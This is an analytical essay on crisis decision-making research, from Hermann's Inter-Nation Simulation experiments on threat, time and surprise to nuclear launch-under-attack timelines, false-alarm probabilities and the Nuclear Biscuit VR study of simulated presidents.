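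The surviving finding is fairly modest. People who play rival alliances come to distrust the other side in roughly the way real alliances did. This gives some support for using the INS to study suspicion, but not for using it to study time pressure, because her hypotheses concerned who was hostile to whom and didn't address how long anyone had to decide.

### A test of haste or a script

Whether a replay is good depends on its purpose. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, counted simulations as one kind of theory and argued that it makes little sense to ask if a theory is valid without asking for what purpose. A model that gives the right answer may satisfy a forecaster, but someone who wants to know why events happened may learn very little from it, because a model can match the outcome for the wrong reasons.

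In the 1961 runs, the students received messages taken from the crisis, played leaders whose traits they had been chosen to share, and worked with national resources set to suit the period. Each of these steps made the simulation more like 1914, but also made it harder to attribute any resemblance in the results to the students' own reactions under pressure. A close match with history might have come from the materials, while a different outcome could have been due to the students, the missing map or the formulas. A replay has to leave out enough of the story that the players can change it, and nobody knows in advance how much that is.

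Both runs replayed the same hurried crisis, so they can't show the effect of haste without a slower version for comparison. A test would give some groups Germany's ultimatum with its 12-hour deadline and others the same ultimatum with, say, 12 days, using enough groups of each kind to average out differences in personality. If the groups with more time found a settlement more often, time would be the likely reason.

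The result of such a test is uncertain. The political scientist Jack Levy asked whether the war came from the leaders' interests and the limits on their choices or from their mismanagement of the crisis. He concluded that the alliances, the balance of power and the leaders' troubles at home already made war likely when the Archduke died, and that the leaders' limited room for manoeuvre shrank as the crisis went on. The sociologist Theodore Abel had gone further in 1941, arguing that leaders never decide on war impulsively but make a calculated decision long before the fighting starts. Holsti cited Abel as evidence against his own hypotheses.

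Abel's view fits Vienna better than St Petersburg, where the Tsar ordered general mobilisation, cancelled it and ordered it again within two days. Levy's view is harder to answer, because the documents cannot show what would have happened with more time. If he is right, more time in the last week of July would have made the telegrams calmer, but quite possibly would not have prevented the war.

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had large language models act for the countries in the two world wars and in China's Warring States period, to find out whether wars can be avoided at turning points in history. Such a system removes the Hermanns' most obvious limitation, which was how few times they could repeat the replay with students. A researcher can run July 1914 hundreds of times and change a single message or deadline between batches.

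Recognition is a much worse problem with language models. The Hermanns worried about a messenger's remark and a few students who might have guessed that the crisis was July 1914. A language model has almost certainly been trained on many accounts of that crisis, probably including some of the telegrams that the Stanford group coded. Changing the countries' names may not disguise such a famous sequence of an assassination, an ultimatum to a small neighbour and a series of mobilisations, and newer models are likely to be better at recognising it. A model that mobilises Russia on 30 July may be responding to the pressure of the situation or repeating the history in its training data, and running the simulation a thousand times would not show which. A researcher would do better to invent a crisis that has no recorded ending.

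## Hermann's experiment on threat, time and surprise

Two years after the 1914 replay, Charles Hermann ran a larger experiment in which players governed invented nations, so they had no history to recognise. They faced situations that differed in threat, decision time and surprise. Hermann sent Project Michelson a final report on crisis decisions in April 1965. He described the experiment in a 1969 book, *Crises in Foreign Policy*, and again in a 1972 chapter, "Threat, Time, and Surprise".

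The book opens with Korea in 1950 and Cuba in 1962. Both fit Hermann's definition of a crisis, but American leaders went to war over Korea and settled the Cuban crisis without war. Hermann wanted to know what makes a government act in a crisis, and whether a crisis changes how the government decides.

### Petty officers as heads of government

The players were 325 US Navy petty officers, who took part at the Great Lakes training centre in the autumn of 1963. Nobayashi, in *国際危機研究の枠組* ("A Framework for Research on International Crises"), a Japanese research note from the early 1970s, describes eleven runs of seven periods each. That comes to about thirty players per run, enough for six governments of five. Hermann introduced the test situation in the last period, so the players had spent six periods building up something they might not want to lose. But players who knew the run was about to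 end also knew they would not have to live with the consequences, which could produce a deadline effect.

Hermann wanted each government to work a little like a real one. A central decision-maker headed it, and other players handled domestic policy, foreign affairs and the armed forces. Nobayashi's diagram also shows a post labelled ADM, presumably the "aspiring decision-maker" that Coplin mentioned. Hermann gave the posts fixed duties and levels of authority and made some of the communication between them indirect. His instructions should also have led the head of government to work closely with the domestic official, and the foreign official with the military one.

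Judging by the number of written messages, only the first pair formed. The players sent most of their messages to the central decision-maker and few to one another. Even before a crisis began, each government was therefore closer to a boss with assistants than to a set of ministries with their own views. The assistants had little authority to lose, which affects any finding about who decides in a crisis.

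Petty officers were a reasonable choice in some ways because, like officials and unlike many students, they were used to working in a hierarchy. But they had no experience of diplomacy, and the Navy had trained them to refer hard decisions to a superior. If a simulated government under threat left the decision to one person, this could be a general human response or a result of naval training. Hermann would have needed a second group of players, from a less hierarchical organisation, to tell the difference.

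Hermann collected the written messages, recorded the governments' meetings and gave the players questionnaires after the periods. He could therefore compare some of what the players did with what they said they had done, and the two did not always agree.

### One ultimatum with two deadlines

In this invented example, which uses only the rules of the INS, decision time is the one thing that changes. A government has belonged to the same alliance for several periods. A messenger brings a note in which the strongest nation on the other side demands that the government leave its alliance and threatens to attack if it refuses. Nobody has hinted at such a demand before. The government has ten minutes to reply in the short version and an hour in the extended version.

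The threat and the surprise are the same in both versions. The deadline transforms the decision, as Hermann's definition requires, because afterwards the players are either out of the alliance or under attack. Suppose that a message to an ally and the ally's reply take eight minutes. A government with ten minutes can ask its ally for help once and must accept the answer. A government with an hour has time for seven exchanges, which is enough to bargain, while another player can approach the international organisation or try to split the rival alliance.

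An experimenter could reduce surprise by letting the players learn one period earlier that the rival was preparing such a demand, so that they could plan a reply. The experimenter could lower the threat by changing the demand in the note to a small trade concession. Two levels each of threat, time and surprise give the eight combinations in Hermann's cube.

Hermann used the British note to Washington of 21 February 1947 as a historical counterpart to the extended version. The note told American officials, to their surprise, that Britain would stop its financial aid to Greece, then fighting a civil war, from 1 April. They had 39 days before the aid ended, and the work that began with the note led to the Marshall Plan within fifteen weeks. Hermann thought that such a situation favours officials who already have an idea that nobody would support in normal times. If Britain had given three days'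 notice, the threat and surprise would have been much the same, but Washington could probably have done little more than send money.

The example also shows that the result depends on how search is measured. A group that thinks of three responses in ten minutes has found fewer than a group that thinks of six in an hour, but it has worked three times as fast. An experimenter will therefore conclude that haste reduces search if he counts the alternatives, but that haste increases it if he calculates the rate. The total is usually the better measure of decision quality, because a government can only choose an option that somebody has thought of. The rate may be more informative about how haste affects thinking.

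The experiment also depended on players noticing the differences in threat, time and surprise. Someone with an hour to decide could feel more rushed than someone with ten minutes. Hermann wrote that the experimental data supported treating all three as properties of the situation as well as perceptions held by decision makers.

### Two traits were enough

Hermann had expected a distinctive effect only when high threat, short time and surprise occurred together. Nobayashi reports instead that high threat was essential but needed only at least one of the other two traits. Players who faced such a combination made decisions in a markedly different way from players in the other five types of situation.

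Nobayashi took this as fairly good but incomplete support for Hermann's model. That seems generous, because the model's most distinctive claim had failed. The result fits a simpler rule that a serious threat changes how people decide if it leaves them unprepared or hurried.

The pattern also allows a partial answer about haste. Four pairs of situations in the cube differ only in decision time:

| Threat | Awareness | Did short and extended time fall into different groups? |
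|---|---|---|
| High | Anticipated | Yes |
| High | Surprise | No |
| Low | Anticipated | No |
| Low | Surprise | No |

A short deadline made a large difference only when the players faced a serious threat that they had expected. When a serious threat surprised them, they decided in the crisis manner whether they had ten minutes or an hour. By the same reasoning, surprise had a large effect in one pair of situations out of four, and threat in three.

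Smaller differences could still exist within each group, and Hermann had not predicted this grouping. There are 127 ways to divide eight situations into two groups, so a researcher who looks for a pattern afterwards has a good chance of finding one. The rule is simple enough to be plausible, but it needed a new experiment to test it.

If the rule holds, Brecher was right that a crisis does not require surprise. But the Berlin ultimatum of 1961, which was neither sudden nor urgent, would count as an ordinary situation, although Brecher's definition can include it. The rule also fits Thomas Halper's 1971 argument, cited by Nobayashi, that leaders who feel trapped, or compelled by their own earlier decisions, can start making decisions as they would in a crisis, even without surprise. The ministers of July 1914 described themselves in almost those terms.

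Hermann continued to treat time and surprise as separate factors added to a threat. A later study by Hermann and Dayton examined how much urgency and surprise policymakers perceived along with the threat in 81 crises that crossed borders, according to Syracuse University's *Research Publications*.

### Thirteen confirmed hypotheses out of twenty-six

Besides testing the model as a whole, Hermann tested 26 specific hypotheses, each of which compared crisis with non-crisis. Thirteen passed his statistical tests and ten did not. The remaining three were inconsistent, which means that different kinds of data, such as the messages and the questionnaires, gave different answers. Fourteen of the hypotheses concern how a government behaves:

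| What Hermann expected in a crisis | Result |
|---|---|
| More action | Inconsistent |
| More hostile acts towards whoever caused the situation | Confirmed |
| More exploratory acts towards them | Confirmed |
| Fewer cooperative acts towards them | Confirmed |
| More agreement on which national goals are affected | Confirmed |
| Higher priority for the goal most affected | Not confirmed |
| Less search for information about the situation | Not confirmed |
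| Less search for different solutions | Inconsistent |
| Fewer solutions identified | Inconsistent |
| Fewer people exercising authority | Confirmed |
| Less confidence that the decision will protect the goal | Confirmed |
| More search for support for the decision | Confirmed |
| More communication within the government | Confirmed |
| More communication with other nations and bodies | Not confirmed |

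The other twelve concern what makes a government in a crisis more or less likely to act, and five of them passed.

At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would confirm one or two of the 26 hypotheses, far fewer than the thirteen that were confirmed. However, the hypotheses overlap, since a government that becomes more hostile to a rival will almost inevitably cooperate with it less. Players in the same government also influence one another, as do governments in the same run. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 325 and may be closer to eleven, the number of runs. With so few independent cases, a moderate effect could easily fail to reach significance, so an unconfirmed hypothesis may still be true.

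Each hypothesis compares crises with non-crises, so a confirmed result shows the combined effect of threat, short time and surprise. It doesn't show, for example, that short time alone caused the loss of confidence. The comparison may also have hidden some effects. If two types of situation that lack one trait of a crisis still produce crisis behaviour, counting them as non-crises makes the difference between crises and non-crises look smaller than it is.

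### Search and alternatives

Hermann's experiment did not clearly support the common belief that leaders consider fewer options and ask fewer questions when they are short of time. His results were mixed on whether players searched less for different solutions and on whether they identified fewer. They did not confirm that players looked for less information about what was happening. However, *Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Gilbert, 1975), a review of stress research for the Pentagon, listed the effect of time pressure on the number of alternatives among the well-supported findings.

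One likely reason is that a crisis both encourages and limits search. In Hermann's account of surprising threats with extended time, the threat to an important goal motivates people to search, and the time allows them to do it. In a crisis the motive is just as strong, but people have much less time to search. The two effects could roughly cancel out, so comparing crises with all other situations would show little difference even if time pressure did reduce search. Comparing high-threat surprises with short and extended time directly would separate the effects, because the motive would be the same in both.

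The confirmed rise in exploratory acts fits this explanation. Players in a crisis probed the nation that had caused it, which is also a way of getting information. A player who cannot wait for complete information may send a note to see how the other side reacts. If coders classify the note as "action", they will not count it as search.

Two further hypotheses bear more closely on decision quality. Hermann expected that a government that had done little searching, or had considered few proposals, would ordinarily hold back but would be more likely to act in a crisis. The experiment supported neither hypothesis. This is mildly reassuring, because the worst combination is a government that knows little and acts anyway. But the evidence is only two failed tests on a small sample.

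### Who decided, and how much they talked

Fewer people exercised authority in a crisis, as Hermann had expected. This matches the Korean and Cuban cases, in which a president and a small circle of advisers made the decisions. It is weak evidence about the rank of those who decide, because a simulated government of five people had no lower officials to bypass. The drop is notable because so much already went through the head of government.

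Six years before the book, Hermann had published a theory of what happens when authority contracts in this way. As Shapiro and Gilbert summarise it, the remaining decision-makers come under more stress. They then quarrel more, use fewer channels of communication, change the organisation's standards and withdraw from some of its tasks. The quarrelling closes more channels and drives more people to withdraw. No experiment had tested any of this at the time.

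The experiment supported the first step but complicated the rest. Communication inside the governments rose in a crisis, and Shapiro and Gilbert note that the players also perceived the increase. More messages can still travel through fewer channels. If most of them go to the central decision-maker, that person has more to read when there is least time to read it, while the others wait for an answer. The conditions for this were present, though it may not have happened in every simulated government.

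Players in a crisis agreed more about which national goals the situation affected, but people can agree that their alliance is in danger and still argue bitterly about whether to fight for it. Hermann expected real leaders to keep personal antagonism down in a crisis, but none of his 26 hypotheses tested whether it rose or fell. The closest was that personal conflict would be less likely to stop a government from acting in a crisis than at other times. There was a parallel hypothesis about contracted authority, and the results supported neither.

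### Less confidence and more need for support

Players in a crisis were less confident that their decision would protect the goal at stake, and they tried harder to find support for the decision. Hermann had expected both results, drawing partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and try to reduce it. Someone who has just made a grave choice and doubts it will work can reduce that discomfort by finding others who approve.

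Players sought more support, but the tests did not confirm that they communicated more with the outside world overall. The simplest explanation is that they sent more appeals for backing and wrote less about routine trade and aid. This change could be unwelcome to an ally, because a government that writes after it has decided mainly wants approval, whereas it might have accepted advice beforehand.

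Threat and surprise, rather than haste, may have lowered their confidence. In his essay on the cube, Hermann proposed that confidence would be highest when leaders perceive little threat, had anticipated the event and have little time. He reasoned that when an event is minor and expected, officials with a short deadline act only if they are already sure, and otherwise let the matter pass. A short deadline on its own might therefore select for confident decisions. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison of crisis with non-crisis could not test it.

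Vilho Harle reviewed the book in *Kirjallisuuden tarkastelua* ("Reviews of Literature") and pointed to strong support for the idea that people in a crisis feel they have to act but doubt that they will succeed. Harle suggested that this combination might describe a crisis better than Hermann's definition. It is a convincing description of how a crisis feels, but it would be less useful as a definition because an investigator could identify a crisis only after seeing how people reacted.

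### When players acted

Hermann expected governments to be more likely to act in a crisis, but his data on this were inconsistent. A crisis seems to have changed the kind of action players took more reliably than the amount. They became more hostile and less cooperative towards the nation that had caused the situation, and they also probed it more.

In a crisis, players were more likely to act if they thought a hostile nation had caused the situation, and less likely if they thought a friendly one had. They were also more likely to act if they believed the other side had caused it deliberately. Hermann tested whether players held back when they believed it was an accident, but the data did not confirm that they did.

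If that difference is real, a government may not be able to calm a crisis by explaining that it was all a mistake, because the explanation may remove a reason to act without giving a reason to wait. It is also possible that few players thought they were looking at an accident, since the situations were designed to be threatening, and so the test had few such cases to draw on. Ambiguity did not reliably hold the players back either. Other INS runs made the situation much more ambiguous by having an unidentified nation attack.

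Players were also more likely to act in a crisis when they thought their nation's survival was in danger, and when the threatened goal had been important to them beforehand. But stronger nations were not reliably more likely to act than weaker ones. Nobayashi connected this with the Stanford group's finding that in 1914, leaders who felt sufficiently threatened went to war despite knowing that they were weaker. The two results are consistent, but failing to find an effect of strength in a simulation is weak evidence for a claim about the leaders of 1914.

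Nobayashi went further and argued that Hermann's results, like those for 1914, contradict Abel's view that leaders decide on war by calculation. The argument relies on the two hypotheses about alternatives and the one about confidence. The results on alternatives were inconsistent, and the result on confidence shows only that players doubted their decisions. Doubt about a risky choice may well come from careful calculation. Abel was also writing about decisions that leaders reach long before the fighting starts, whereas Hermann's players had a single period.

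The experiment is a poor guide to how often real governments would act. Harle's review also covers a comparison by Hayward Alker and Ronald Brunner, who introduced the same event, a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, into three kinds of simulation. In a free-form game for senior officials, it led to nuclear war between East and West. In the INS and an all-computer model, there was no obvious danger of war. Alker and Brunner thought this was mainly because the free-form game used the names of real states and expert players. If the format alone can determine whether an event leads to nuclear war, the frequency of action in one format cannot be generalized to the real world. It is safer to generalize from differences between conditions within the same format, and Hermann mostly reported those.

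Harle also complained that Hermann had not justified his choice of hypotheses well enough and had hardly compared the results with other research, even other crisis simulations. By the early 1970s, according to Nobayashi, scholars had proposed more than a hundred hypotheses about crisis decisions, many of which repeated or contradicted one another. Harle's complaint is fair, because a list of 26 results is more useful if readers know which ones other methods have also produced.

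### Decision quality without a right answer

Hermann measured how players decided and what kind of action they took, but none of the 26 hypotheses concerned whether the decision was good for the nation that made it. Nobayashi saw this as the main gap in the work, and wanted research to trace how the situation affects the way a group decides, and how that affects the result. Researchers could then ask what kinds of organisation cope well with a crisis, which Hermann's comparison of situations could not answer.

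The INS could have supplied a rough score, because its formulas calculate whether leaders keep office and how much capability a nation has left. An experimenter could compare governments that had ten minutes with governments that had an hour. But Hermann introduced the situation in the last period of each run, so the results could not show a decision's later effects. A decision that looked successful at the end of that period might have ruined the nation two periods later.

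The measures of process are hard to judge as good or bad without a result to compare them with. When fewer people decide, a government may act in time, or it may leave out the one official who knows better. Lower confidence may reflect confusion or an accurate view of the odds. The number of alternatives is also a limited measure, because a group can list many bad ones. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a threat combined with haste or surprise changes how a group works, but it doesn't show whether the group then makes worse choices.

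A test of decision quality needs a situation in which some choices are better than others for reasons the players could discover. In the ultimatum example, the experimenter might make the rival's threat a bluff and give an ally the information that proves it. Some governments would have time to send that ally one message, and others seven. The experimenter could then count how many governments in each group gave in to the bluff, and how many of those had asked the ally what it knew.

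## Retaliate or wait when the attacker is unknown

A government that receives an ultimatum knows who sent it and may have time to ask an ally for advice, but after a missile warning, leaders may not know who is attacking or have time to consult allies. Satellites and radars indicate that something is coming, officers judge whether the signal is real, and one person may have to choose between firing back at once and waiting for better information.

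### Thirty minutes, or fifteen

Missiles fired from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near its shores in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The United States keeps an option called "launch under attack", which is to fire its own land-based missiles after the enemy's have taken off but before they land. To use it, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, discuss it, decide, and launch within that time.

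In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), an infrared satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch. A fictional scenario in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, gives the duty officer less than two minutes to evaluate the signal and report it. US crews need about two minutes to launch missiles from silos and twelve to launch them from submarines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* subtracts these launch times from 30 minutes, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything before the US launch.

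The upper figure is probably too generous, because a missile that has only just left its silo is still close to the incoming warheads. A RAND report from 1975, which the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) describes, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. These estimates give a rough budget in minutes:

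| | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection and first evaluation | 3 | 3 |
| Launching silo missiles and getting them clear | 7 | 7 |
| Left for everything else | 20 | 5 |

"Everything else" includes holding a conference of senior officers, finding the president, and explaining the options. Analysts therefore estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide, a figure the Congressional Research Service repeated in 2024. If the missiles came from a submarine close to the coast, a president who was asleep might have no time at all.

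The deadline exists mainly because missile silos are fixed targets. In 1968 the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command worried that Soviet submarines could hit its silos before the missiles left them, and a history it compiled that year suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer. American submarines at sea are much harder to find and could still retaliate the next day. In Charles Hermann's terms, the decision is transformed when the silos are hit, but the leader loses only one way of responding. The threat to the command system is a better argument for a fast launch, because surviving submarines are of little use if nobody with authority can reach them. The Congressional Research Service treats the loss of that system as more important than the loss of weapons.

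The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says the American procedure is meant to keep the decision with the president rather than the military and to allow a rapid response. That speed is risky because the president needs nobody's agreement, and nobody can call the order back if the warning turns out to be false, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out. In the defence act for 2019, Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president longer to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues responded to the request at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Their report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, lists a launch on false warning among the worries behind the request.

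### What one more check is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a leader could gain by waiting for a second sensor. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. These numbers are invented, and no one has published such rates for a real warning system.

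In 10 million such moments, an attack is under way in 1,000, and the sensor detects 990 of those. In the other 9,999,000 moments it gives 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9 per cent.

Attacks are so rare that even a sensor that seems almost perfect gives ten false alarms for every real one. A leader who launches on the first alarm would therefore nearly always start a nuclear war by mistake.

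A second, independent sensor of the same quality would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks and only 10 of the 9,999 false alarms, so two alarms together mean a 99 per cent chance of attack. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the chance drops from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A leader who waited for confirmation would not launch in about 10 of the 990 real attacks, but would avoid 9,989 mistaken launches.

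All of this depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. If some of the false alarms have a cause that sets off both sensors, the second alarm adds much less:

| Share of false alarms with a cause common to both sensors | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Two alarms leave the leader with roughly even odds that the attack is real when only one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, and the second alarm adds no information when all of them do. A shared cause misled several command posts in November 1979, when computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at each post because all the screens were displaying data from one exercise program. Officers found the mistake by checking directly with the satellites and radars, none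 of which had detected a missile.

Engineers try to avoid shared faults by using sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that Chinese experts are interested in fusing data from different kinds of sensor, and are optimistic that artificial intelligence can separate real alarms from false ones. Fusion may give a clearer picture, but designers can unintentionally lose the protection of separate sensors if it merges two independent readings into one before a human sees either.

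A second check takes time, since a radar cannot see a missile until it has risen above the horizon. Whether to wait for that check depends on what the leader would otherwise do. For a regional war, US Strategic Command accepts some risk of false warnings to gain more time to alert people, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026). This makes sense when the response is to take shelter, because people can come out again if the warning was false.

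The answer also depends heavily on the first number, the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 990, whatever they were before. If leaders in the middle of a bad crisis believe the chance is already 1 in 100, a single alarm raises it to 91 per cent. They may be right to take an alarm more seriously in a tense month than in a quiet one. But nobody can measure the first number, so leaders have to judge it from what they believe about the enemy's intentions. Frightened leaders may well set it too high, and an alarm would then make them nearly certain of an attack.

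### Weapons that can wait

A state can easily follow the advice to wait for a second sensor if its weapons will survive the delay. In a 1964 INS study called WINSAFE II, John Raser and Wayman Crow of the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute in La Jolla, California, tested what happens when a state can delay its response to an attack without losing the means to respond. The Navy's Polaris submarines were giving the United States that ability at the time.

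Deterrence theorists had a clear reason to welcome weapons that can survive an attack. A state that has them does not have to choose between using its weapons and losing them, so a false alarm is less dangerous, and its rival gains less from striking first. But a government that no longer fears a surprise attack could take greater risks elsewhere, and a rival without such weapons may feel more exposed than before. Engineers can calculate how many missiles will survive, but the political effect depends on how both sides behave once they know this, which Raser and Crow could observe in a simulation.

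Ten years later, Hermann, Hermann and Cantor (1974), in *Counterattack or Delay*, looked more directly at the moment of decision. They reanalysed a series of simulation runs in which a nation received warning of an imminent strategic attack but did not know who was attacking. The players could counterattack or delay retaliation. Out of a broad array of possible influences, seven appeared important in determining which they did:

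- whether the nation had a system that would let its weapons survive;
- its economic capability;
- its force capability;
- how much tension the decision-makers perceived in the world;
- how ambiguous they thought the situation was;
- their decision style, or habitual way of making choices;
- their self-esteem.

Only the first of these seven is the technical fix that deterrence theorists recommended, while four concern what the decision-makers believed or what kind of people they were. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the stability of deterrence in an extreme crisis depends on more than invulnerable weapons. Two governments with equally safe missiles could respond differently to the same alarm because different people were in charge, so engineering alone may not remove the danger of a warning.

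For most of the seven variables, common sense could justify an influence in either direction. The arguments below are not findings from the study, but they show why somebody had to watch players decide:

| Variable | Why it might encourage a counterattack | Why it might encourage delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon survival system | Without one, waiting may cost the weapons | With one, the nation can retaliate later |
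| Economic capability | There is more to protect from a second wave | The nation can absorb a blow and recover |
| Force capability | The nation has the means to hit hard | Enough weapons should survive |
| Perceived tension | An attack seems more likely to be real | Any mistake could spread into a general war |
| Perceived ambiguity | A hidden attacker seems especially hostile | There is no clear target |
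| Decision style | Some people want the matter settled | Some people want more information first |
| Self-esteem | A confident leader trusts a first judgement | A confident leader can bear to look passive |

Force capability played a part in these runs, whereas in Hermann's main experiment stronger nations were not reliably more likely to act in a crisis. Both results can be true, because the main experiment covered many kinds of action, including notes and appeals, while the players in these runs faced possible destruction. In that situation, the number of weapons a nation owns affects how many it will have left after an attack.

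A reanalysis has weaknesses that a planned experiment can avoid. Some of the seven variables may have emerged by chance, and only new runs could show which ones. The same may be true of Hermann's grouping of situations. The experimenters could give a nation a weapon survival system, but they could not assign a player high self-esteem or a sense that the world was tense, so something else about those players, such as general anxiety, might have affected both their perceptions and their choice.

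### Whose missile is it?

The second sensor in the calculation above can confirm that an attack is real, but it may not identify the attacker. Suppose two alarms have made an attack 99 per cent certain, and advisers think one rival is 70 per cent likely to be responsible. The chance that a counterattack on that rival would hit the real attacker is then 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69 per cent. In the remaining cases, the leader would kill people in a country that had not attacked and probably start a second war with it. More sensors of the same kind would hardly improve the 69 per cent figure, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about who attacked.

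Whether leaders would face this doubt depends on where the missile is launched. A satellite that detects a launch from a silo field also shows which country the field is in. A launch from the open ocean is much harder to attribute because several states have missile submarines. The INS has no map, so its players, unlike real officers, could not use the launch site as a clue. The simulated warning was therefore more like an attack from the sea, or an AI incident whose origin nobody can establish, than a Russian launch from land.

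Without evidence about the source, leaders will probably blame their existing rival. Perceived tension could therefore be more dangerous than the first calculation suggests, because it raises both the estimated chance that the alarm is real and the estimated chance that the rival is behind it. A third state that wanted two others to fight would only need to attack when they already expected the worst of each other.

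Paul Davis of RAND reached a conclusion similar to that of Hermann and colleagues by a different method. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he argued that the vulnerability of weapons and command systems mattered, but that analysts usually overemphasized it relative to leaders' fears, fatalism and state of mind. He wrote short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, compared them with research on errors in human reasoning, and arranged the results as a tree of possible routes to the decision. Most routes involved desperation rather than calculation. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first.

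Davis's stories can't show how likely any of this is, and he said that nobody could validate such models empirically. He did point out that if a country's plans require prompt retaliation, and its leaders doubt that they could decide and launch in time after a warning, they may come to think that they have to strike before any warning arrives. Short decision time can therefore push leaders toward attacking days before an alarm, while they still have plenty of time to think. He also listed some reasons for hope, including political leaders' reluctance to be overawed by technical military calculations and their tendency to seek a range of advice, though advice can help only if they have time to hear it.

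### President for eight minutes

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg, built a modern version of the warning in virtual reality. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's identification codes. A participant puts on a headset, takes the oath as president, and soon learns that missiles are approaching. The participant then has minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys the American land-based missiles.

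From September to December 2021, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals in one experiment and two controlled observations, according to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of what participants did in the headset and of their interviews afterwards. According to press reports, a 2020 demonstration gave the president 15 minutes. By the time of a podcast interview with Weiner (Riles, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*), participants played the president for eight minutes and had about seven to decide.

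Riles reports that two thirds of the participants chose to launch nuclear weapons, and often escalated the conflict, even when advisers warned them that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. Kütt had earlier put the result more strongly, telling a reporter that "most people picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond", in an article reposted by the International Society for Presence Research as *'15 minutes to save the world'*. A third of the participants is more than "very few", but the two statements may refer to different groups, such as the students alone and everyone together. It is safest to say only that a clear majority launched.

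Weiner and Kütt concluded that a US president might not meet the basic expectations of rational choice when facing an incoming strike, according to a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The share of participants who launched does not prove this on its own, because someone who believed the attack was real and had heard for years that deterrence requires retaliation could give a reason for launching. The interviews are more worrying. Weiner found that people fell back on learned phrases and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. A president who launches mainly to avoid losing the silos has chosen that goal because it is the only one with a deadline.

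The figure also cannot show how much of the behaviour came from haste without a slower version for comparison. A slower version would be hard to design, because a participant with seventy minutes would know whether anything had exploded. It would need a different source of uncertainty, perhaps a warning about missiles that had not yet been launched.

Because nobody dies in a virtual reality simulation, people may press a button that they would never press in office. Still, the simulation puts participants in a position much closer to a president's than a questionnaire could. Their inexperience is also less of an objection here than it was when petty officers played diplomats, since real presidents have never made this decision before either. Richard Burt, a former chief American negotiator in strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, said that people come out of the simulation changed.

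### The options on the card

In the virtual reality simulation, officers offered participants three options, and Kütt counted declining all three as a decision not to respond. Weiner later wondered whether people in that position forget that they can decline. In a survey experiment, she gave some respondents a list of strikes with different death tolls and others the same list with an explicit "don't launch" option. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Many of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties, as Weiner explained in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* in August 2025.

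So some of the people who launched in the headset had probably wanted to wait but took the mildest option they were shown. This differs from the usual explanation that pressure makes people aggressive. It also suggests a more specific version of the finding, inconsistent in Hermann's experiment, that people in a crisis identify fewer solutions. The solution they miss under pressure may be the obvious one of waiting.

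A larger experiment studied lists of options without time pressure. Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024 about a hypothetical war with Iran. The United States was going to win the ground war, but the number of soldiers it would lose varied between groups of respondents. Respondents could continue the ground war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half read 2 million.

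Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8 per cent when the scenario did not mention American losses to 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000. For the larger strike, it rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. The researchers then showed everybody both strikes and asked again. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, and 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which one supporter called "kind of like a bargain".

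People may change their answers simply because they are asked the same question twice, but this is unlikely to be the main cause here. The other half of the sample was first offered only the smaller strike, and their total support barely moved, from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent, when the larger one was added. *Scientific American* had compared the result to the decoy effect, a sales technique in which a bad offer makes another look good. The published study gives a more careful account, in which adding the larger strike had little effect, but adding the smaller one to a list that had contained only the larger persuaded many people to cross the nuclear threshold.

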